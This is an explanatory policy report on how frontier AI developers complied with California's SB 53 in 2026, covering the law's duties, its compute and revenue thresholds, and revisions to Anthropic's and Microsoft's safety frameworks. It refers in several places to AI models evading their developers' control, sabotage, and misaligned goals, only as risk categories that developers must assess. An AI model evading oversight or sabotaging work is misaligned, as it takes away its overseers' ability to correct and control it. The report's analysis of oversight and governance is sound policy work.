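# How frontier AI developers complied with California's SB 53 in early 2026

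## What SB 53 requires and what developers had promised before

SB 53, formally the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, is a California law on the most serious risks from the most advanced general-purpose AI models, in effect since 1 January 2026. Before then, companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had voluntarily published safety policies on those risks. Each company decided what to include in its policy, and no law specifically prohibited it from rewriting or abandoning that policy.

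Under SB 53, a large developer still writes its own safety policy, deciding which dangers to test for, how to test for them, and how much danger calls for more protection. But it must now publish the policy, follow it, and make no materially false or misleading statement about it. *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* (Singer and Phillips-Robins, 2025) points out that the statute doesn't require the policy to adopt any particular standard or method. Judging compliance therefore requires reading the statute alongside the developer's policy, which contains most of the testable detail.

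### The duties in order

The duties fall on two groups. A frontier developer is a company that has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations. A large frontier developer is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, also took in more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in an online archive of AI laws and policies, has the enacted text in full. In the order in which a developer meets them, the duties are these:

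1. A large frontier developer must write, publish on its website, implement and comply with a frontier AI framework, the document that describes how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk. It must review the framework at least once a year and give reasons in public for any material change.
2. Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report by the time it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. A large developer must add summaries of its risk assessments for that model.
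3. A large frontier developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its own internal use of its models. It does so every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it sets and communicates to the agency.
4. Every frontier developer must report a critical safety incident to the same agency within 15 days of discovering it. Where the developer finds an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, which may be the police.
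5. No frontier developer may gag or punish employees who handle the risk of such incidents for disclosing a catastrophic danger or a violation of the law to the authorities or to the right people inside the company. A large developer must also give those employees an anonymous internal channel.

SB 53 also prohibits frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. Large developers also may not make such statements about whether they are following their frameworks. The law exempts statements that a developer made in good faith and that were reasonable in the circumstances. A large developer that sincerely but wrongly believed it was following its framework may have a defence to the charge of misleading the public, but the statute has no matching defence to the charge of failing to comply with the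 framework.

SB 53 requires every frontier developer to report incidents. It also requires a yearly review of the framework, with updates "as appropriate", so a company that properly reviewed its framework and changed nothing would have complied. Singer and Phillips-Robins instead describe incident reporting as a duty of large developers and say that companies must update their frameworks yearly. Smaller developers have several of the law's duties, but its civil penalty applies only to large developers.

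### Catastrophic risk

Most of the duties depend on what counts as a catastrophic risk, and the legislature drew the term narrowly. It means a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's development, storage, use or deployment of a frontier model will materially contribute to a very large harm in a single incident. The harm is large enough only if more than 50 people die or suffer serious injuries, or if property damage and losses exceed $1 billion. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things:

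- giving expert-level help in the creation or release of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carrying out, with no meaningful human oversight, intervention or supervision, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human had done it;
- evading the control of its developer or its user.

Several exclusions narrow the term further. It does not cover risks from information that is publicly available in much the same form from a source other than an AI model of this kind, or risks from lawful activity of the federal government. It also does not cover risks from a model acting together with other software if the model did not contribute materially to the harm. A fall in a company's share value does not count as damage to property.

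The single-incident condition excludes harms that build up from many small events, such as a long run of separate frauds, however large the total. On its plain wording, the definition covers a criminal who uses a model to build a biological weapon, but the oversight condition seems to exclude one who closely directs a model through an attack on a power grid, because a human supervised the attack. The statute does not define "meaningful" oversight, so a court could perhaps read the clause more broadly. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison of developers' voluntary policies by a non-profit that studies dangerous capabilities in AI models, lists attackers who use AI to automate or enhance cyberattacks among the threats those policies most commonly address. A developer's framework can therefore cover harms outside the statutory definition. It is uncertain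 whether California could enforce those parts, since SB 53 defines a framework as a set of protocols for catastrophic risks.

### The ten subjects of a framework

A framework must describe how the large developer "approaches" each of ten subjects. In the order of the statute, with the legal phrasing put into plainer words, they are:

1. Standards: how the developer builds national standards, international standards and the industry's agreed best practices into the framework.
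2. Thresholds: how it defines the levels of ability at which a model could pose a catastrophic risk, and how it finds out whether a model has reached one. It may use several tiers.
3. Mitigations: what protections it applies in light of those assessments.
4. Decisions: how it reviews the test results and the protections before it releases a model or puts it to extensive use inside the company.
5. Third parties: how it uses outsiders to assess the risks and to judge whether the protections work.
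6. Updates: what prompts it to revise the framework, and how it decides that a model has changed enough to need a new transparency report.
7. Security: how it guards the weights of unreleased models (the numbers that training adjusts, and which amount to the model itself) against theft or tampering by outsiders or its own staff.
8. Incidents: how it spots critical safety incidents and responds to them.
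9. Governance: how it makes sure, through its internal organisation, that people actually carry out everything above.
10. Internal use: how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk from its own use of its models, including the risk that a model gets round the mechanisms for overseeing it.

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025), in its September 2025 analysis of the final bill, said that SB 53 prescribes no particular standards and simply has developers explain "whether and how" they assess, mitigate and manage catastrophic risks. The statute itself says only "how". The difference could matter for a developer that employs no outside assessors, which on the committee's reading could comply by saying so. The bill's history favours that reading, at least for third parties. The version in the committee's earlier analysis required developers to undergo annual third-party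 audits of their compliance with their own safety protocols, starting in 2030. Legislators removed that requirement, so it would be odd if the duty to describe an approach still imposed it.

From a framework alone, an outsider can mainly check whether it covers all ten subjects and describes something recognisable as an approach to each. A thin framework may pass. Developers also have an incentive to be vague, because writing "as appropriate" throughout carries much less legal risk than making precise promises they could break. Two frameworks can therefore both comply with SB 53 while committing their developers to very different things.

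### The Seoul commitments

Most of the companies that must now write a framework under SB 53 were already familiar with this kind of document. In its findings, the legislature acknowledged that the major developers had already made such frameworks an industry best practice, and objected only that not all of them reported consistently or sufficiently.

Much of that practice goes back to a summit in Seoul in May 2024, where the British and South Korean governments announced voluntary pledges called the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The sixteen initial signatories included Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI, according to the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024). Under the text in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each company promised to publish a safety framework on severe risks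 before the next summit, in France in early 2025. The framework was to set thresholds at which a risk would be "intolerable" unless the company reduced it, and to explain how the company would keep risks below them. A company that could not do this would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all". Signatories also promised to publish their reasons when their approach changed, and to explain what part, if any, governments, academics and other outsiders played in assessing their models.

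Four more companies signed the commitments later, bringing the total to twenty. By December 2025, METR had counted twelve published policies. Its index, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, lists six signatories that had published no framework, including the French developer Mistral AI and the Chinese developer Zhipu AI. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on devices. The commitments contained no sanction for missing the deadline.

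### How a threshold-based policy works

Nine of the twelve policies rely on capability thresholds. A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability that the developer names in advance, along with the safeguards it will apply to a model that reaches it. The aim is to decide on the response before the developer has a finished, commercially valuable model ready to release.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), version 2.2 of a policy first released in September 2023, shows the steps. One of its thresholds, CBRN-3, is the ability to significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and then use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Under this version, Anthropic first checked whether a model was notably more capable than the last one it had tested thoroughly. A model met that standard if automated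 tests in the risky fields showed a gain worth a fourfold increase in "effective compute", a measure of training scale that also counts better methods, or if six months of further training and other improvements had accumulated. If it met neither condition, it needed no more testing.

Otherwise Anthropic ran a comprehensive assessment, in which it had to show that the model was sufficiently far below the threshold. If it could not, it would treat the model as having crossed the threshold and apply a stricter set of safeguards called ASL-3, which meant protections against persistent attempts at misuse and security strong enough to stop non-state thieves from taking the weights. It could release the model once it had applied these safeguards and confirmed that the model did not need the next level, ASL-4. If it could not put the ASL-3 safeguards in place immediately, it would act promptly to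 reduce the interim risk to "acceptable levels", and the company would decide what was acceptable.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) recounts that in May 2025 Anthropic added safeguards to its model Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model needed them. Nobody had shown that the model had crossed a threshold, and Anthropic's policy did not require anyone to. The episode also illustrates that when a threshold is worded as "significantly help", an outsider can perhaps confirm that the developer ran the process it described, but will find it much harder to confirm that the developer reached the right answer.

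The other main developers used the device in their own ways. OpenAI had two levels: a model at "High" capability needed sufficient safeguards before release, and one at "Critical" needed them even during development. Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, worked with "Critical Capability Levels" and a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable, which an internal body had to approve before release. Meta asked whether a model would uniquely enable someone to carry out one of a list of threat scenarios. xAI relied heavily on numerical benchmarks, which METR found unusual among the twelve. METR recorded the policies of these five as follows in December 2025:

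| Developer | Policy in December 2025 | Dangers covered |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy, version 2.2 | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; autonomous AI research; cyber operations |
| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework, version 2 | Biological and chemical threats; cybersecurity; AI self-improvement |
| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework, version 3.0 | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; cyber; harmful manipulation; machine-learning research; misalignment |
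| Meta | Frontier AI Framework | Cybersecurity; chemical and biological risks |
| xAI | Risk Management Framework | Malicious use, including weapons of mass destruction and cyber weapons; loss of control |

Some of these documents had already changed considerably. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 2.0 dates from October 2024, version 2.1 from March 2025 and version 2.2 from 14 May 2025. OpenAI adopted its original Preparedness Framework in 2023, before the Seoul summit.

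The table shows that some voluntary policies would need changes before they could serve under SB 53, because they do not cover everything in the statutory definition. Meta's list omits models that evade control, one of the three kinds of incident in the law, and neither Meta's list nor OpenAI's includes radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all had thresholds for AI that speeds up AI research, which SB 53 does not mention and would cover only if it led to one of the listed incidents.

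A larger difference is that none of the ten subjects requires a developer to name a point at which it would stop. The most demanding promise made in Seoul was to hold back a model whose risks the company could not bring below its thresholds. *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, the July 2025 announcement by the bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, described the bill as codifying the voluntary commitments. That is a fair description of the duty to publish a framework, but the bill did not codify the promise to hold back a model. METR found conditions for halting deployment in the policies of all five companies in the table, and conditions for halting development in all but xAI's. SB 53 makes such a promise binding if it appears in the developer's framework, but a developer that leaves it out does not violate the law.

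### Where the law came from

SB 53 was Wiener's second attempt. The Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) reported that the first, SB 1047, would have required developers to submit safety plans to the state attorney general and keep the ability to switch off models under their control, and would have made them liable for harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. He objected in the Office of Governor Gavin Newsom's *Governor Newsom announces new initiatives to advance safe and responsible AI* (2024) that the bill applied strict standards to any large system, even for basic functions, whether or not anyone deployed it in a high-risk setting. (SB 53 also selects models by size, and addresses that objection mainly by requiring less of their developers.) The same day, Newsom asked three academics for advice, and their working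 group published its report in June 2025 under the motto "trust but verify". Bommasani and colleagues meant that policy should draw on what developers know about their own technology while ensuring that others can check their claims. They warned that transparency is often insufficient for accountability without some means of verification. Wiener rebuilt SB 53 around the report that July. By September legislators had narrowed it again: besides dropping the audits, they removed contractors from the whistleblower protections and moved assessments of internal use from public disclosure to confidential summaries for the state. Newsom signed the bill on 29 September 2025. The three leaders of the working group said in the Office of Governor Gavin Newsom's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025) that the law "moves us towards" the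 principles in their report.

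## Which companies and models the law covers

SB 53 covers a company only if it meets the law's compute threshold of 10^26 operations. Covered companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue have heavier duties, including the framework. Microsoft, Amazon and NVIDIA have revenues far above $500 million, but the law applies to them only if they meet the compute threshold.

### The compute test

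Singer and Phillips-Robins explain that the count includes the first long training run, later fine-tuning (further training on selected examples) and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). It does not include the computing that a finished model uses to answer questions. The law can cover a developer before it has a finished model, because starting a run above the threshold is enough, according to the summary in the National Law Review's *California's SB 53* (2026).

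The usual estimate for the main training run is:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the model's weights, and tokens are the short pieces of text it learns from. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token in training. About two are used to make a prediction, and about four more to work out how to correct it. Many large models use only some of their parameters for any one token, and the estimate counts only those parameters.

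Take a model with 500 billion active parameters and 33 trillion training tokens:

6 × (5 × 10^11) × (3.3 × 10^13) = 9.9 × 10^25

That is 1% below the threshold, so the model would not be a frontier model if the developer stopped there. But by the same formula, further training on about 333 billion tokens would use up the remaining 10^24 operations. In reinforcement learning, the model must also generate the answers that the training program scores, which takes roughly two more operations per parameter for each token. If those operations count as training, about 250 billion tokens would be enough. A developer that used a tenth as much compute on reinforcement learning as on the main run would finish at about 1.09 × 10^26 operations, over the threshold. It could therefore release a model the law doesn't cover, train it further, and have to publish a transparency report by the time it released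 the new version.

The test is harder to apply to a company that adapts someone else's model. The statute adds the compute used in the original training run to the compute used in any later changes that "the developer" makes to an earlier model, but it is not obvious whether that developer must also have done the original run. If it need not have, a small firm that used little compute to fine-tune a model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations would become a frontier developer. The wording does not clearly rule this out, though it would be a strange result for a law aimed at a few companies.

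Distillation raises the opposite problem, because a small model trained to imitate a large one keeps much of its ability at a fraction of the compute. New York's RAISE Act, a similar law, originally covered distilled models. According to the Center for Data Innovation's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026), amendments in March 2026 replaced that provision with California's language. Under SB 53, a company that distils a capable model with fewer than 10^26 operations owes no transparency report for it, even if its other models make it a large frontier developer.

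### The revenue test

The revenue test covers the whole corporate group, so an AI laboratory inside a conglomerate counts the group's income from every line of business. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* reports a worry that companies might train just below 10^26 operations or structure their businesses to stay under $500 million. The rule on affiliates makes it difficult to avoid the revenue limit, since moving a model into a subsidiary does not change the revenue counted. No comparable rule prevents a developer from stopping a training run before it reaches the compute threshold.

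Because the revenue test uses the previous calendar year, a start-up that first passes $500 million during 2026 becomes a large frontier developer only in 2027. Until then it must publish transparency reports and report incidents, but it doesn't need a framework. A fast-growing company without a framework is therefore not violating that requirement if its revenue was $500 million or less the year before.

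### Outside estimates

SB 53 does not require a developer to publish its training compute or to declare that the law covers it, and developers seldom volunteer either, so outsiders have to estimate the compute. If they don't know the number of parameters and tokens, they can work from the hardware. A developer training on 100,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations a second, would reach the threshold of 10^26 operations in about 29 days if the chips ran at 40% of full speed, and in about 39 days at 30%. Someone who knows the number of chips, and that the run took "about a month", therefore can't tell whether the model exceeds the threshold. An estimate can settle that question for a model at five times the threshold, but not for one so close to it that a 1% error in the number of tokens changes the answer.

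Analysts who wrote about the law after its signing in September 2025 gave quite different accounts of its reach:

| Source | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Singer and Phillips-Robins, October 2025 | A few models over the line, including recent ones from OpenAI and xAI; other major laboratories likely to follow soon |
| United States Studies Centre | Three models, from developers "like OpenAI and xAI" |
| Brookings | No current model over the line, but five to eight companies covered |
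| Epoch AI, as reported by the Center for Data Innovation | xAI's Grok 3 first over the line, in February 2025; about 30 notable models by 2027 and over 200 by 2030 |

The Brookings estimate has held up worst, and was probably wrong when it appeared. Brookings put the threshold "several orders of magnitude" above current training runs, but Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the compute behind AI models, estimated that Grok 3 crossed it months before Newsom signed the law. Brookings also estimated that the law would cover five to eight companies, yet it would cover none if no company had trained or begun to train a model above the threshold. The article introduces large frontier developers by their revenue alone, which may explain the number. The law may still cover all the companies it names as examples (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft), but the article gives no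 good reason to think so.

The United States Studies Centre's *Landmark laws for AI transparency* broadly agrees with Singer and Phillips-Robins on the number of models, but is less reliable on the law. It puts the maximum fine at $10 million and says the state attorney general adjusts the definition of a large developer. The National Law Review puts the maximum at $1 million per violation and describes a yearly review by the California Department of Technology, which can only recommend changes.

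Both counts described late 2025, and neither is reliable for 2026. Singer and Phillips-Robins's prediction that other laboratories would soon cross the threshold seems to have held up better than the counts. Anthropic was not among the developers they named, yet it had a compliance framework by December 2025. Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, a study of how developers revise their safety policies, found that Anthropic's promise to explain changes follows SB 53 almost word for word. A company would have little reason to write such a document if it expected to stay well below 10^26 operations, though this does not prove that Anthropic had passed that threshold.

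### Microsoft, Amazon, NVIDIA and others

Microsoft is the clearest case of a company that has prepared for the law without conceding that the law applies to it. It first published its Frontier Governance Framework in February 2025, under the Seoul commitments, and revised it a year later. In the change log of the *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), Microsoft says that SB 53, the RAISE Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI prompted the revision. It lists "aligning the scope" with regulation among the changes.

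Under the revised text, Microsoft runs an initial set of benchmarks on "any model that is in scope for frontier model requirements under applicable laws". The text names SB 53 and the EU AI Act among those laws, but doesn't identify any Microsoft model that is in scope. SB 53 might not cover a model that Microsoft tests under this rule. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if it was trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold, so a model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations could be in scope in Europe but not under SB 53.

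Microsoft also tests models that it has substantially fine-tuned, including other companies' models, if the fine-tuning used more than a third as much compute as training the base model. If Microsoft doesn't know the base model's compute, the threshold is a third of 10^25 operations, so it evidently expects to build on some models whose training compute it can't find out. Fine-tuning that adds 2% to the compute of a model already at 9.9 × 10^25 operations would put it over SB 53's threshold but would not trigger Microsoft's fine-tuning test. Microsoft would have to test that model under its general promise to test whatever the law covers.

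If a model shows advanced abilities on the benchmarks, Microsoft assesses it more deeply and rates it low, medium, high or critical for each dangerous capability. Microsoft must bring a high or critical rating down to medium or low before release, and it promises to pause development and deployment if it finds a risk it cannot sufficiently mitigate. If Microsoft is a large frontier developer and this is its framework under SB 53, the promise to pause is binding, at least for catastrophic risks.

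On the same assumption, Microsoft's framework has two weak points. The 2026 revision added loss of control, which corresponds to the statute's category of models that evade the control of their developer or user. But Microsoft sets no risk levels for it and writes that it is still researching how to evaluate the risk and what level would be acceptable. SB 53 requires a large developer to describe how it defines and assesses its thresholds, and saying that research continues does little to meet that requirement. The framework also has no section on catastrophic risk from Microsoft's internal use of its own models, another of the ten required subjects. If Microsoft has not trained a model using more than 10^26 operations, neither gap violates SB 53.

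Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026), published later, doesn't resolve the question. It describes the revision as a response to emerging regulation and to feedback, and adds that the changes "do not reflect shifts in operational policy". It also presents MAI-Thinking-1, Microsoft's own general-purpose reasoning model. Microsoft therefore does more than distribute other companies' models, but it is unclear whether it has met the law's threshold.

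Amazon and NVIDIA had both published safety policies by METR's December 2025 count. They wrote these policies early that year for the Seoul commitments, before Wiener added the framework duty to SB 53, so the companies could not have cited that duty in the original texts or acknowledged that it applied to them. Zhu looked for every public version of twelve developers' policies and found at least two labelled versions from seven of them: Anthropic, Google DeepMind, xAI, OpenAI, Meta, Microsoft and the South Korean internet company Naver. Amazon and NVIDIA are not among the seven.

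This is weak evidence about whether either company complies. Zhu also found nine cases in which a developer had changed a file's text but kept the same label or address, so a file with an old label may contain newer text. A company can also publish a separate document for SB 53 and leave its voluntary policy unchanged, as Anthropic did. If Amazon or NVIDIA has never begun training a model above the law's compute threshold, the law does not require it to publish a framework. An outsider would need evidence of both the training run and the missing document to show a violation.

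### Whether the line is in the right place

Critics of the compute test argue that it will cover too many models and also miss some that matter. The Center for Data Innovation, a technology-policy think tank, objects that lawmakers set the threshold to cover a handful of systems, but it will soon cover a couple of hundred. That increase is less worrying than it sounds because Epoch AI's projection counts models, and one company can train dozens. A large developer needs only one framework for all its frontier models, though it must publish a transparency report for each one it releases.

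The more serious concern is that the law could miss dangerous models. The Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* estimates that algorithmic efficiency doubles about every 16 months. At that rate, a model that took 10^26 operations to train in January 2026 would take half as many by May 2027 and a quarter by September 2028. Developers could then match the abilities of today's frontier models without coming under the law. Singer and Phillips-Robins wrote in October 2025 that the latest models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek already fell below the threshold, although US government testers had found them far easier to hijack or jailbreak than similar models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

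A paper from the Carnegie Endowment (2025) proposed regulating large developers as companies, rather than regulating particular models or uses. SB 53 partly follows this approach, since its framework duty falls on the company, but a company is covered only if it trains a sufficiently large model. The European Union also uses a compute threshold but made it more flexible. A developer there can argue that its model is less capable than the most advanced ones, and the European Commission can amend the threshold. In California, the Department of Technology makes its first yearly recommendation in 2027, and any change then requires the legislature to act.

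*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a November 2026 Carnegie report with Scott Singer as lead writer, treats coverage as unsettled. It lists which companies should be covered, along with how detailed frameworks should be, among the design choices California makes at the start of implementation. *Regulating the Frontier* (Bailey, 2026), an American Enterprise Institute report, defends mandatory transparency as the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than prescriptive rules can follow. That is a good argument for letting developers write their own frameworks, but it gives less support to the 10^26 threshold, which is itself a fixed rule about a changing technology. California may soon revisit which companies it covers. *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies* (Washenko, 2026) reported in December that a new bill, the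 Assure Act, would extend the state's AI rules to more companies.

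## Anthropic: a compliance framework beside the Responsible Scaling Policy

Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework on 19 December 2025, thirteen days before SB 53 took effect. According to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025), Anthropic was the first major AI company to set out how it would comply. The company said it would use the framework for SB 53 "and other regulatory requirements" and keep its older Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary statement of what it thinks best practice should be, even where that differs from the law.

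Since December, the legal force of an Anthropic promise has depended on which of the two documents contains it. The company's earlier endorsement of SB 53 had given readers reason to expect that the Responsible Scaling Policy itself would become binding. When Anthropic (2025) endorsed the bill on 8 September, it wrote that the bill would formalise practices it already followed, and gave the policy as its first example. It expected the law to make developers publicly accountable for the commitments in their frameworks, with financial penalties, and warned that without such a law developers might cut back their safety programmes to compete. It also wanted the law to go further, by requiring more detail about tests and letting regulators update the rules.

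### What the compliance framework covers

The framework covers three groups of risk: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; and AI sabotage and loss of control. Anthropic sorts its models into tiers of capability within each group. The groups match the incidents in SB 53 fairly well. The match is least obvious for a model that, with no meaningful human oversight, does something that would be theft, extortion, assault or murder if a person did it. Anthropic's announcement has no separate heading for that, though the sabotage and loss-of-control group may cover some of it.

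In March 2026, Anthropic added early tiers for harmful manipulation. By then it was calling its risk groups "systemic risk categories", the European Union's term rather than California's. Manipulation is not one of the incidents listed in SB 53, so this part of the framework probably exists for Europe, and California probably could not enforce it.

The table compares the ten subjects that SB 53 requires with Anthropic's December announcement, the passages that Zhu describes or quotes from the July 2026 version, and the Responsible Scaling Policy in force on the day of the announcement.

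| Required subject | Compliance framework | Responsible Scaling Policy, version 2.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Standards | Mentioned in neither source | Names outside security standards, such as ISO 42001 and NIST 800-53 |
| Thresholds | Tiers of capability for each group of risks | Four thresholds, and a watch list for cyber operations |
| Mitigations | Anthropic's approach to mitigations | The ASL-3 safeguards against misuse |
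| Decisions | Mentioned in neither source | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide |
| Third parties | Independent review of security controls | Outside experts' input, and a yearly outside review of procedure |
| Updates | A changelog with reasons within 30 days of a material update | Board approval and a changelog |
| Security | Protection of model weights | The ASL-3 safeguards against theft |
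| Incidents | Response to safety incidents | Internal procedures and exercises |
| Governance | Mentioned in neither source | A responsible officer, anonymous reporting and reports to the board |
| Internal use | Tiers for sabotage and loss of control, including automated research | A written case on misaligned models at one research threshold |

The announcement does not mention outside review or updates to the framework, so the table's entries for those two subjects rely on Zhu alone. Neither the announcement nor the passages from Zhu mention standards, decisions or governance. The framework may still cover them, since the announcement is only a summary and Zhu quotes only parts of the text. These three subjects are still the first to check for gaps, because the Responsible Scaling Policy already covers them and Anthropic might have seen little need to repeat itself. If the framework did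 omit one of them, Anthropic could not easily point to the Responsible Scaling Policy instead, because it has declared that policy voluntary.

The entries for third parties and internal use also cover less than they appear to. SB 53 requires a developer to describe how it uses outsiders to assess catastrophic risks and the protections against them, and a review of security controls covers only part of that. Anthropic's page about voluntary commitments names the UK AI Security Institute, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and METR as outside testers, but the statute requires Anthropic to describe their work in the framework itself. For internal use, Anthropic must explain in the framework how it manages the risk that a model evades oversight inside the company. A tier shows when Anthropic would consider that risk serious, but not what it would then do.

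### The voluntary policy in force that day

Version 2.2 of the Responsible Scaling Policy covered fewer risks than the compliance framework but was more explicit about what would happen if safeguards failed. It had two thresholds for weapons and two for AI that automates AI research. It had no threshold for cyber operations, which Anthropic listed among the capabilities that might need stronger safeguards and promised to keep studying. Anthropic left persuasive AI out of its commitments because it considered the capability not yet well enough understood. The compliance framework, which the law requires, now goes further on both cyber offence and manipulation than the voluntary policy did.

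Version 2.2 set out steps for cases where a model needed the ASL-3 safeguards and Anthropic could not apply them at once. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, could approve interim measures that gave the same assurance, such as moving the model's weights to an isolated network. If these were not enough, Anthropic would withdraw the model from use and offer a less capable one or, where the problem was security, delete the weights. It would also pause training on any model at least as capable until the ASL-3 security measures were in place. Anthropic expected to need these stronger restrictions only rarely.

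The policy also required those security measures to protect weights from criminal groups, terrorists, corporate spies and ordinary employees. It did not require them to stop state programmes that specifically targeted Anthropic, or the roughly ten non-state groups with comparable resources. Anthropic expected to need 5–10% of its employees on security and related work.

In a footnote, Anthropic said it "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" if another developer passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards and thereby posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic would then acknowledge the overall level of risk and press the US government to act. The promises to pause and to delete weights were therefore technically conditional from the start, although Anthropic opened the policy by describing it as a public commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models without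 adequate safeguards.

### What version 3.0 loosened

Anthropic replaced its Responsible Scaling Policy on 24 February 2026, less than eight weeks after SB 53 took effect. It now separates what it will do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends to the whole industry. It turned several former commitments into recommendations or dropped them.

The promises to delete weights and to pause training are gone. In their place, Anthropic says what it will do in three situations, two of which involve "highly capable" models, meaning roughly those that could fully automate or dramatically speed up the work of large, top-tier research teams:

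- If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and there is clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and will delay development and deployment until it has one.
- If there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, Anthropic will match their level of protection, and will delay until it does.
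- If one competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost or less, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay.

None of these covers a close race in which some competitors have weak safeguards. Anthropic wrote that this situation had not yet arisen but was likely enough to prepare for. Version 3.0 contains no promise to pause in such a race, where keeping one would set Anthropic back the most.

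Version 2.2 required any model that dramatically accelerated AI research to be protected, at minimum, against theft by state-level attackers. Version 3.0 instead recommends roughly that standard to the industry. Anthropic itself commits to completing ambitious research projects on security and to logging and analysing all its critical development work.

Version 3.0 of the policy has one threshold for automated research, down from two. The lower of the earlier thresholds, AI R&D-4, was the ability to do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic. A model that reached it would have required Anthropic to write an "affirmative case" explaining how it had reduced the risks from misaligned goals to acceptable levels. The higher threshold, AI R&D-5, was the ability to fit two years of AI progress, at the average pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. Anthropic estimated that effective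 compute had grown about 35-fold a year over that period, by multiplying the yearly gains from more computing (4.2), better algorithms (2.8) and better methods after training (3). Two years of progress in one would then be 35², or about 1,200-fold, which Anthropic rounded to 1,000. Version 3.0 keeps the two-years-in-one test but drops the calculation and has no equivalent of the lower threshold.

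The timing makes that last change harder to defend, because Anthropic removed the threshold just as its models were approaching it. Two weeks earlier, on 10 February, Anthropic had concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross AI R&D-4, but added that ruling this out was becoming increasingly difficult and depended on more subjective judgements than it would like. It still published a report on sabotage risk, as it had promised to do for models clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5. However, version 3.0 makes high-stakes sabotage a separate category and requires Anthropic to report on it.

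Anthropic also dropped some smaller commitments. It no longer promises to keep a list of capabilities that may need stronger safeguards, or to notify the US government when a model needs more than the baseline protections. The policy also no longer covers cyber operations or radiological and nuclear weapons. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, written for the AI governance research organisation GovAI, Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund suggest that Anthropic may have come to think these risks unlikely to cause catastrophic harm. The policy and the compliance framework also define catastrophe differently. Version 3.0 of the policy uses "catastrophic risk" for the most severe harms, such as existential threats or the destabilisation of global systems, and a footnote leaves SB 53's definition to "separate compliance frameworks". A radiological attack that killed 60 people would be a catastrophe under SB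 53 but probably not under the Responsible Scaling Policy.

### What version 3.0 added, and what moved

The main addition is the Risk Report, which Anthropic publishes every three to six months. Unlike a system card, which describes one model at release, a Risk Report covers all the models Anthropic offers to the public at the time, plus any internal model that it judges to pose significant further risks. It always covers internal models doing large-scale, fully autonomous research. For each threat, Anthropic must estimate the risk that remains after its safeguards, and it must explain whether the benefits justify the overall risk. If Anthropic finds between reports that an internal model falls within this scope, it has 30 days to publish a discussion of how the model changes the analysis.

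Stricter rules apply in two cases. Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that advises on policy changes, must both approve a report if the decision to go ahead relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models make the world risky anyway. If Anthropic significantly redacts a report on a highly capable model, it must show a nearly complete version to at least one independent reviewer and ask for public comments within 30 days. Anthropic decides whether the model is capable enough and the redactions significant enough to require this outside review. In February it said that none of its models required one yet, though it was running trials.

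Version 3.0 also introduced a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy. Anthropic grades its own progress and describes the goals as "not hard commitments". One goal is to find weaknesses in its safeguards more effectively than the hundreds of outsiders in its bug bounty programme.

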